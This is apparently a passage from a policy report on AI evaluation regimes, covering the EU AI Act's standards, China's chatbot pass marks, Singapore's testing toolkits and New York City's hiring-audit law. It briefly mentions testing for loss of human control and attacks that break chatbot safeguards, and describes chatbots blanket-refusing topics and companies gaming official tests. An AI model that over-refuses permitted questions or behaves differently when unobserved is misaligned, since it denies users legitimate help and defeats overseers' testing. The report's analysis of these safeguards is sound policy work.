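Car ratings are a promising precedent. Under a New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP), an independent body crashes new cars and publishes star ratings. The European programme, Euro NCAP, released its first results in February 1997. Within months, the Volvo S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants, although car makers had responded to the first results by protesting that no car could.

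The star ratings are also related to injury risk in real crashes. In *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*, Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) estimated from Swedish accident records that the risk of fatal injury was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of 32 percentage points either way. This supports the test's validity, but it does not show how much of the improvement in car safety came from publishing the results, since laws and technology changed in the same years.

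Carmakers respond most to what a safety rating covers. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began to test crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Many carmakers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did well again.

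Restaurant hygiene grades are a weaker precedent than they once seemed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Many supporters of disclosure laws cited the result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with more data, traced the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had struck southern California before the grades began, and found no good evidence that grading had reduced illness. Higher scores alone are poor evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may be reluctant to deny a restaurant an A over one or two points.

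Drivers and diners also choose for themselves, which makes both cases easier than AI. An employer buys a hiring tool, but the applicants suffer from its mistakes. The employer may care mainly about price and speed, and a public card showing a large gap between groups may not change which tool it buys. The risk of a lawsuit gives it some reason to care about the gap, but in the United States the federal government has just reduced that risk.

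Applicants rejected by a hiring tool are affected by a product they did not choose, much as pedestrians are when a car hits them. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection from the start, but reported it separately from the occupants' stars. The first car to earn four stars for pedestrian protection, the Citroën C6, came in 2005, eight years after the programme began. Buyers' indifference may not explain the whole delay, because protecting pedestrians may be the harder engineering problem. In 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian score part of the overall rating, so a carmaker could no longer earn top marks while neglecting it. An AI register could similarly refuse an accuracy certificate to any hiring tool with a poor result on equal treatment.

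The best evidence from AI itself suggests that publicity can work even when the victims are not the customers. *Gender Shades* named three companies whose face-analysis products often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. About a year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested those products, along with products from Kairos and Amazon, which the first study had not named. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, to between 2% and 17%. The rates for Kairos and Amazon were 23% and 31%.

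That comparison covers only five companies, and the named ones may have had other reasons to improve. But it fits the idea that companies fix what embarrasses them, whoever their customers are. A register is unlikely to attract as much attention as Gender Shades, which journalists covered because it was a striking story about famous companies. Few of them will read a new card once the register holds thousands.

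The 2025 version would partly remedy this by giving anyone directly affected by a registered system its identifier or a link to its card. A rejected applicant could then learn which tool had assessed her and how it compares with others. She still could not choose a different tool, but she could complain, sue or tell a reporter, which is hard to do without knowing that the tool exists.

### Letting private regulators choose the methods

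Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, divide the work differently. They doubt that governments have or can hire the technical skill to write good rules for AI, and they object to leaving the rules to industry's standards committees, which aren't accountable to voters. In their plan, the government sets the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and every company in the field has to buy the services of one of them. The private regulator chooses how to achieve the required results, for example by writing rules and carrying out inspections, or by building software that continuously monitors the company's system.

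Buckley and colleagues would fix the measures without setting an acceptable score, whereas Hadfield and Clark would fix the acceptable outcome and leave the methods open. Hadfield and Clark give the example of seven private regulators for face recognition. Three check that the training data represent the population, three run statistical tests on systems in use, and one convenes jury-like panels of ordinary people to judge whether cases show fair treatment. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts. A company that chooses a regulator licensed in three countries can sell in all three under one set of procedures.

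This arrangement would encourage better methods, which a fixed catalogue may discourage, and would also suit properties that are hard to measure. Hadfield and Clark call technical standards simply inappropriate for regulating discrimination, because courts treat it as a question of law and values, and statistics are only part of the evidence. Their criticism is weaker against a register that publishes an impact ratio without judging whether anyone has discriminated, although whoever chooses the ratio still influences what developers try to improve.

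The main drawback is the loss of comparability. If Tool P's regulator checks training data and Tool R's convenes a panel, nobody can compare the two tools side by side, and the results don't help a plaintiff find a less discriminatory alternative.

The other danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They would have the government measure results and suspend the licences of regulators that fall short. They consider this manageable because the government would have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Both had ties to the AI industry when they wrote, Hadfield as a policy adviser to OpenAI and Clark as a founder of Anthropic.

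Gujarat's pollution audits show how much depends on that supervision. The state could strike off dishonest auditors, but this power did little good while hardly anyone repeated their readings. A government that licensed private AI regulators would have to check their clients' systems itself, using the same measures for every regulator's clients. Otherwise it could not tell a strict regulator from a lenient one. Licensing would also require enough client companies to support several regulators. That is plausible for hiring software, but much less so for the largest AI models, which only a few companies build.

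## Which governments already rely on standard tests or self-assessment?

No government yet combines common measures, a public register and targeted audits as Buckley and colleagues propose, but several have parts of this scheme. Canada has a scored questionnaire. The European Union has a register and will let most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves, though it has hardly any official tests for them to use. China has tests with pass marks. Singapore offers free testing software that companies can choose to use.

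### How does a European standard gain legal force?

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must meet requirements on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act describes these requirements in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or method.

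The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, with essential requirements in the law and technical details in standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how a standard gains legal force:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write a standard for certain articles of the Act.
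2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. The draft goes out for public comment, and the national members vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the text against the Act and its own request.
4. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a developer who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

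Suppose an authority doubts that a hiring tool keeps good enough records. If the developer followed a cited standard on record-keeping, the authority has to show why the tool still falls short. Otherwise, the developer has to persuade the authority that its own method satisfies a loosely worded article. Developers can always choose this harder route because standards are voluntary.

For the third step, the Commission has agreed a checklist with the standards bodies. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and give an objective way to show compliance. A standard for accuracy or bias that met these criteria would come close to a standardised measure, though it could still let the developer set the pass mark.

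### Which systems can developers assess themselves?

Article 43 of the Act sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a developer shows that its system meets the requirements before selling it:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration, courts and critical infrastructure | The developer, under "internal control" |
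| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer or an outside body, as the developer prefers, if it fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under those rules, often an outside body |

The outside body is usually a "notified body", a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the job.

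Under internal control, the developer checks that its management system meets Article 17 and that its technical documents show compliance with the other requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and, in most cases, registers it in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to read the documents before the system goes on sale. But the developer must keep them for ten years and give them to authorities on request, so authorities can still catch a false declaration during that time.

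The developer also chooses the measures. Article 9 requires it to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. One developer of a hiring tool could report precision and another recall, each using its own applicants and its own pass mark, and both could comply. The public will see some of these figures, because developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and most entries in the database will include the instructions. But a buyer could not use the figures to rank the two tools. New York City's hiring law, in contrast, specifies which statistic to use.

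Without harmonised standards, a company that develops hiring software can still complete its self-assessment, although it can't be sure that an authority will accept its methods. A company that develops face-recognition software loses the right to assess itself, because it has no full set of harmonised standards to apply.

From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will also require some deployers to assess for themselves how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and plans to turn it into an automated online tool. Deployers will have to use the final template and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment will have the same weakness as Canada's questionnaire unless the authority checks some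 of the answers against the systems.

### What does the first harmonised standard require?

EN 18286:2026 was the first standard for the AI Act to appear in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October 2026, listed all the other requested standards as still in development. No other standard for the Act appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December.

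The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. A developer has to write down how it designs and tests its systems, manages data and risks, reports serious incidents, keeps records and assigns responsibility. Article 17 requires the developer to specify the test procedures it will run before, during and after development, and how often it will run them. Neither the article nor the standard requires a particular test score.

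A company could follow EN 18286 faithfully and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.66, because the standard has no number at which the tool fails. A good management system does make it more likely that someone will notice the ratio and have to decide what to do about it. The presumption of compliance covers only the management system, so the developer still has to show some other way that the tool's accuracy, training data and human oversight comply.

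EN 18286 gives inspectors a shared list of procedures, which helps them compare many companies, but CEN-CENELEC exaggerates when it writes in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything." CEN-CENELEC also describes the standard as one of the first building blocks of a larger set, which will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Those later standards are more likely to contain tests of the product itself.

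The Commission decided that an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fit Article 17, although accepting it could have saved time. This was partly because the two use different ideas of risk. In ISO's management standards, risk is broadly anything uncertain that could affect an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well while neglecting harm to people.

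### Why did missing standards delay the law?

The Commission first requested AI standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and mainly criticised how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then an extension to August 2025.

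Meanwhile, the first high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It moved the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
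| AI in products with their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley attributes the first of these delays mainly to the missing standards. Under the amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, the duties would have begun a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates give developers certainty, but if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them or lawmakers will have to amend the Act a second time.

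The delay means developers don't have to guess what an authority will accept, but job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, and in some cases longer. According to Cooley, a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without additional obligations until its design changes significantly. This gives a developer with a doubtful hiring tool a reason to release it before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards.

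Article 41 also allows the European Commission to write the missing rules itself by issuing "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

### Who writes the standards, and who can watch?

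The choice of measure can decide who passes, so it matters who makes it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected to leaving it to private standards bodies. Its researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that the EU was using standards for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. How large a gap between groups a hiring tool may produce is partly a political question, unlike how much weight a lift cable should hold, which an engineer can settle.

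The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who was taking part. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. Its legal argument relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, one treating harmonised standards as part of EU law and the other finding an overriding public interest in access to them.

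The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them, and that the rulings therefore do not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said it could not disclose the experts' affiliations because it did not have them, and that the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert. It answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

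That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The results are on a platform that requires a login, the Commission has no official statistics to compare them with, and an "independent" expert might be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission's stronger argument is that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. It warned that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone who worked for an AI developer. Although this is an argument against barring such people, it doesn't justify hiding where they work.

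The Commission attached a reply from CEN and CENELEC to its answer. Their rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on a standard, but every draft goes through a public enquiry that anyone interested can join through a national member. They added that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was customary for other standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can use a public enquiry to object to a bad measure, but they do not learn from it who proposed the measure or what alternatives the committee rejected.

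The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she suggested ways the Commission could push the standards bodies to be more open. Two days later, her office announced these suggestions in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have responded publicly to them, and they defended the existing rules in their earlier reply.

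The Commission may soon have a better chance to change those rules. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the one that governs European standardisation.

### What must developers of general-purpose models test?

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The EU identifies these models partly by the computing power used to train them.

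The EU has no such official protocols. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. The Commission instead refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, academics and civil society. Most leading Western developers signed all of it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

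The safety chapter covers four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with serious cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Developers can study these risks with question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, or experiments that measure how much the model helps a person. The Code prescribes no particular test, but each result should hold outside the test (external validity). It should also be sound under the test's own conditions and not be due to a flaw such as contamination (internal validity). Someone else using the same model, data, code and settings should get a consistent result (reproducibility).

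Evaluators also have to try hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities, using methods that match the skill and resources of likely attackers. The Code asks for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

Two developers can meet all these requirements and still produce results that can't be compared. One might give its model a set of hacking exercises, while the other pays specialists to attack a simulated company network with its model. Each also defines its own levels of risk and decides which level is acceptable. The Code's flexibility is justified because tests of leading models can become outdated as quickly as ARC-AGI-3 did, and a test written into a European standard could be obsolete before the standard is adopted. The EU could make results easier to compare by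 fixing a few common tests for a year at a time and leaving the rest open.

Developers send their results to the Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about evaluation results. The Commission has started by requesting information, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

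### China's pass marks

China has gone furthest in writing numerical thresholds into an official test. Rules from August 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Most public chatbots are covered.

The rules did not explain how to do the assessment. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a method in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on that document and took effect in November 2025. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended, but a company that ignores it will struggle to get its service through the filing process.

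TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. They include content that threatens the state or "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company then has to pass these tests, whose question banks and pass marks for a chatbot's answers and refusals carried over into the national standard:

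| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
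| Questions the service should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company has to check the chatbot's answers with human reviewers, a list of forbidden keywords and a classifier (software trained to recognise unacceptable text). Each check uses at least 1,000 questions and has a 90% pass mark.

The two refusal tests are cleverly paired. A company could easily pass the first by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely sensitive, but the chatbot would then fail the second, which checks whether it answers questions on topics including China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health. Any regulator that sets a threshold for safety could add a matching one for usefulness.

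China prescribes the assessment, which the company can run itself or hire someone else to run. The company sends the report, its keyword list and its test questions to the internet regulator's provincial office. Officials put their own questions to the service before the national regulator decides whether to accept the filing. A company that fails can't launch. The regulator's public list of accepted services had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

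The numbers look stricter than they are, mainly because the company writes its own questions. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 240 of the 2,000 questions in its bank. It scores 88% and fails. If the company replaces 40 of those with questions the chatbot handles well, the score rises to 90% and it passes, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The company can also train the chatbot on the questions before the test.

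A single pass mark for all the risks can also let a chatbot pass while failing some of them completely. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others. If a chatbot fails all 50 questions on three of the 17 but answers everything else acceptably, it gets 150 of 2,000 wrong and scores 92.5%. Separate pass marks for each risk would prevent this, but 50 questions are too few to measure a pass rate precisely, so the banks would need more questions.

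The test has no common answer key either. Each company's reviewers decide what is acceptable, so a strict company may score itself lower than a lenient one with a worse product. The results are therefore better suited to a pass-or-fail decision than to a public comparison.

The official questions partly make up for this because the company does not control them, but they do not guarantee that the service will behave the same way after testing. In July 2024 a developer at a Shanghai internet company told the Financial Times that models had to answer questions during official testing, but that nobody was watching once they went live. Some companies reportedly blocked all questions about President Xi Jinping to avoid trouble. A chatbot that did this could exceed the 5% limit on unnecessary refusals in everyday use.

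Much of the Chinese test measures whether content is acceptable to the Chinese state, so a chatbot that frankly described the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would lose marks. Another government could borrow the sampling rules and the paired refusal tests, but it would need different questions. A pass on the Chinese test would be weak evidence that a chatbot was honest or safe by that government's standards.

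### Singapore's voluntary toolkits

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) built AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and set of software tools. It launched AI Verify as a pilot in 2022 and released the code to the public in 2023. The framework covers 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. Software tests fairness, explainability and robustness (how well a system copes with altered or unexpected inputs). For the other eight principles, the company completes a checklist and gathers documents as evidence.

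A bank could run AI Verify on its credit model inside its own computer system, without sending the model or customer data elsewhere. The software produces a report that the bank can show to customers or regulators, but it sets no pass mark. IMDA warns that completing the test does not guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. The original software was for models that classify cases or predict numbers, and could not test chatbots.

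Project Moonshot, which Singapore's IMDA released in 2024, runs benchmarks on language models and the products built from them, and helps testers look for prompts that defeat a product's safeguards. It can convert a score into a grade from A to E, but each benchmark's author sets the grade boundaries, so an A on one test and a B on another do not show that a product is better at what the first one measures. The grades have no legal effect.

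IMDA followed this with a starter kit for testing applications that use language models, and published a draft in May 2025. The draft focused on four common problems: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It recommends tests for each, some of which companies can run in Moonshot. The kit is closer to Buckley and colleagues' catalogue of measures than the other tools are, because it starts with the finished application and how it could fail.

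The draft drew on a pilot in which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the tools, matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited the application they were testing, so they often had to create new test cases with help from people who knew the work. Standard software can reduce the work of running and scoring such tests, but much of the work of deciding what to ask remains.

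Voluntary tools let companies find faults without fear of a penalty, but they are much weaker for accountability because a company can keep a bad report to itself. Published reports will therefore make products look better, on average, than they are. Buyers can reduce this problem by demanding a report before signing a contract, and governments could do the same for the systems they buy.

The schemes differ most in who sets the threshold and what happens to a developer that misses it:

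| Scheme | Who tests? | What do they measure? | Is there a threshold? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: most stand-alone high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The developer | Management processes, documents and metrics that the developer chooses | The developer sets its own | Declaration, CE mark and usually a database entry; authorities can investigate and impose fines |
| EU: biometric systems without a full set of standards to follow | Usually a notified body | The management system and technical documents, with further tests if needed | No common figure | The developer needs a certificate before sale |
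| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | The developer defines its own levels of risk | Report to the AI Office, which can demand changes, restrict sales or impose fines |
| China: public generative AI services | The developer or a firm it hires, then officials | Training data, answers and refusals | Yes, including 90% acceptable answers and 95% correct refusals | The service can launch only after the regulator accepts the filing |
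| Singapore: AI Verify, Moonshot and the starter kit | Any company that wants to | Fairness, explainability and robustness; for language models, problems such as false answers and data leaks | No official pass mark | A report that the company can share or keep private |

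## What happened when New York City required one fixed statistic?

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a statistic, the impact ratio, and requires employers to publish it. By contrast, the EU lets most developers choose their own metrics, and China sets pass marks but lets companies write their own test questions. The New York law is the closest thing yet to a trial of a compulsory measure with public reporting. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, but there has been little of it so far, and the law has produced few reports.

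### What does the law require?

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

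Under the weight test, whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose two employers use the same scoring tool. One counts the score as 40% of the decision and nothing else as more than 30%, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because it gives the score and an interview equal weight.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores them, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, for a total of 23 in the city's example. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

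Before using the tool, the employer has to post a summary on the jobs section of its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so fines for one tool could reach about $547,000 in a year.

The law sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's examples of a valid audit, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)'s *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law, confirms that a bad result requires no specific action, although other laws against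 discrimination still apply. Illinois has taken a more direct approach, prohibiting discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

The tool's developer has no duties under the New York law. It may arrange an audit for its customers, but each employer is responsible for having one. The law bars auditors who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the developer. But the employer or developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's polluting plants once did, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.

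### Why did so few employers publish an audit?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audit results. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

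The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some use no such tool, and others have decided that theirs carries too little weight for the law to apply. An employer may have posted its audit where the students failed to find it, or sent its notices by email, as the law allows. It may also have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that publish audits, but they can't determine how many break the law because they don't know which employers it covers.

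When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs. Another employer in the study had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place about four months after enforcement began. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had similar results from a longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits*. They looked for audits from July 2023 to November 2024 and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

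Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A low ratio gives a plaintiff evidence for a discrimination case, while a missing audit risks only a fine. If the city had a 5% chance of catching an employer, the expected cost of a year's maximum fines would be about $27,000. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. Withholding bad results would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that employers did so.

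These problems would have arisen with any other statistic, so the fault lies in the law. Wright and colleagues propose applying it to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the output. This would remove most of the uncertainty about who is covered, but employers would lose an incentive to rely less on the software. There is currently no central register of audits, and some employers or auditors have replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erases the record. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool.

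### How did the city enforce it?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

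Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 17 suspected violations, none yet proved, concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits.) All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published something, so the comparison shows how carefully DCWP read audits, but not how many employers should have published one and didn't.

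DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. In one case the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. Even if every call had reached DCWP, most violations would go unreported, because DCWP asks complainants to name the tool, which few applicants could do without a notice.

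DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its lack of evidence is a weak defence, since an agency that rarely looks for violations and loses most of its calls will not see much evidence. DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations fully. The Comptroller found that DCWP had the power to investigate on its own initiative, although Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

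DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Levine, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's October 2026 report *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. If DCWP uses its new capacity to enforce Local Law 144, the Comptroller's findings may soon be out of date.

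### Why are the published ratios hard to trust?

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, some of them bundled in 44 reports. Of these, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. The law requires auditors to count these people but leaves them out of the ratios, and DCWP does not let auditors use software to infer race or sex.

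Missing demographic data can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the highest group's rate is 50%. The ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. Assuming all 50 were Black, the rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, if the tool rejected them all, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is very unlikely, because the applicants with missing data can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%, which is still high for figures that employers present as reassuring.

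Pooled data can also hide an employer's own results. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from many employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Those employers may have hired for quite different jobs. If one supplied data on 500 of 50,000 applicants, its own results could be very poor without visibly changing the ratio on its website. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

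When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP sets no requirements for it. In at least one case an auditor gave invented applicants random scores. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is.

Auditors differed even in how they applied the formula. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A clearer definition or common software would prevent this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their auditing firm built to do the law's calculations. But they too list data reliability among the unsolved problems, and software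 can't recover answers that applicants never gave.

The rules specify who may be an auditor in much more detail than how to audit. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out these audits, warn in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that auditors left to make these choices themselves will produce work of uneven quality.

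More than half of the 116 audits (53%) had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because each audit can report many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios that could fall below 0.8, and each had an independent 4% chance of doing so, 56% of audits would have at least one low ratio. With groups as small as the 12 women in the city's example, some of the low ratios will be due to chance.

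### What would a perfect impact ratio still miss?

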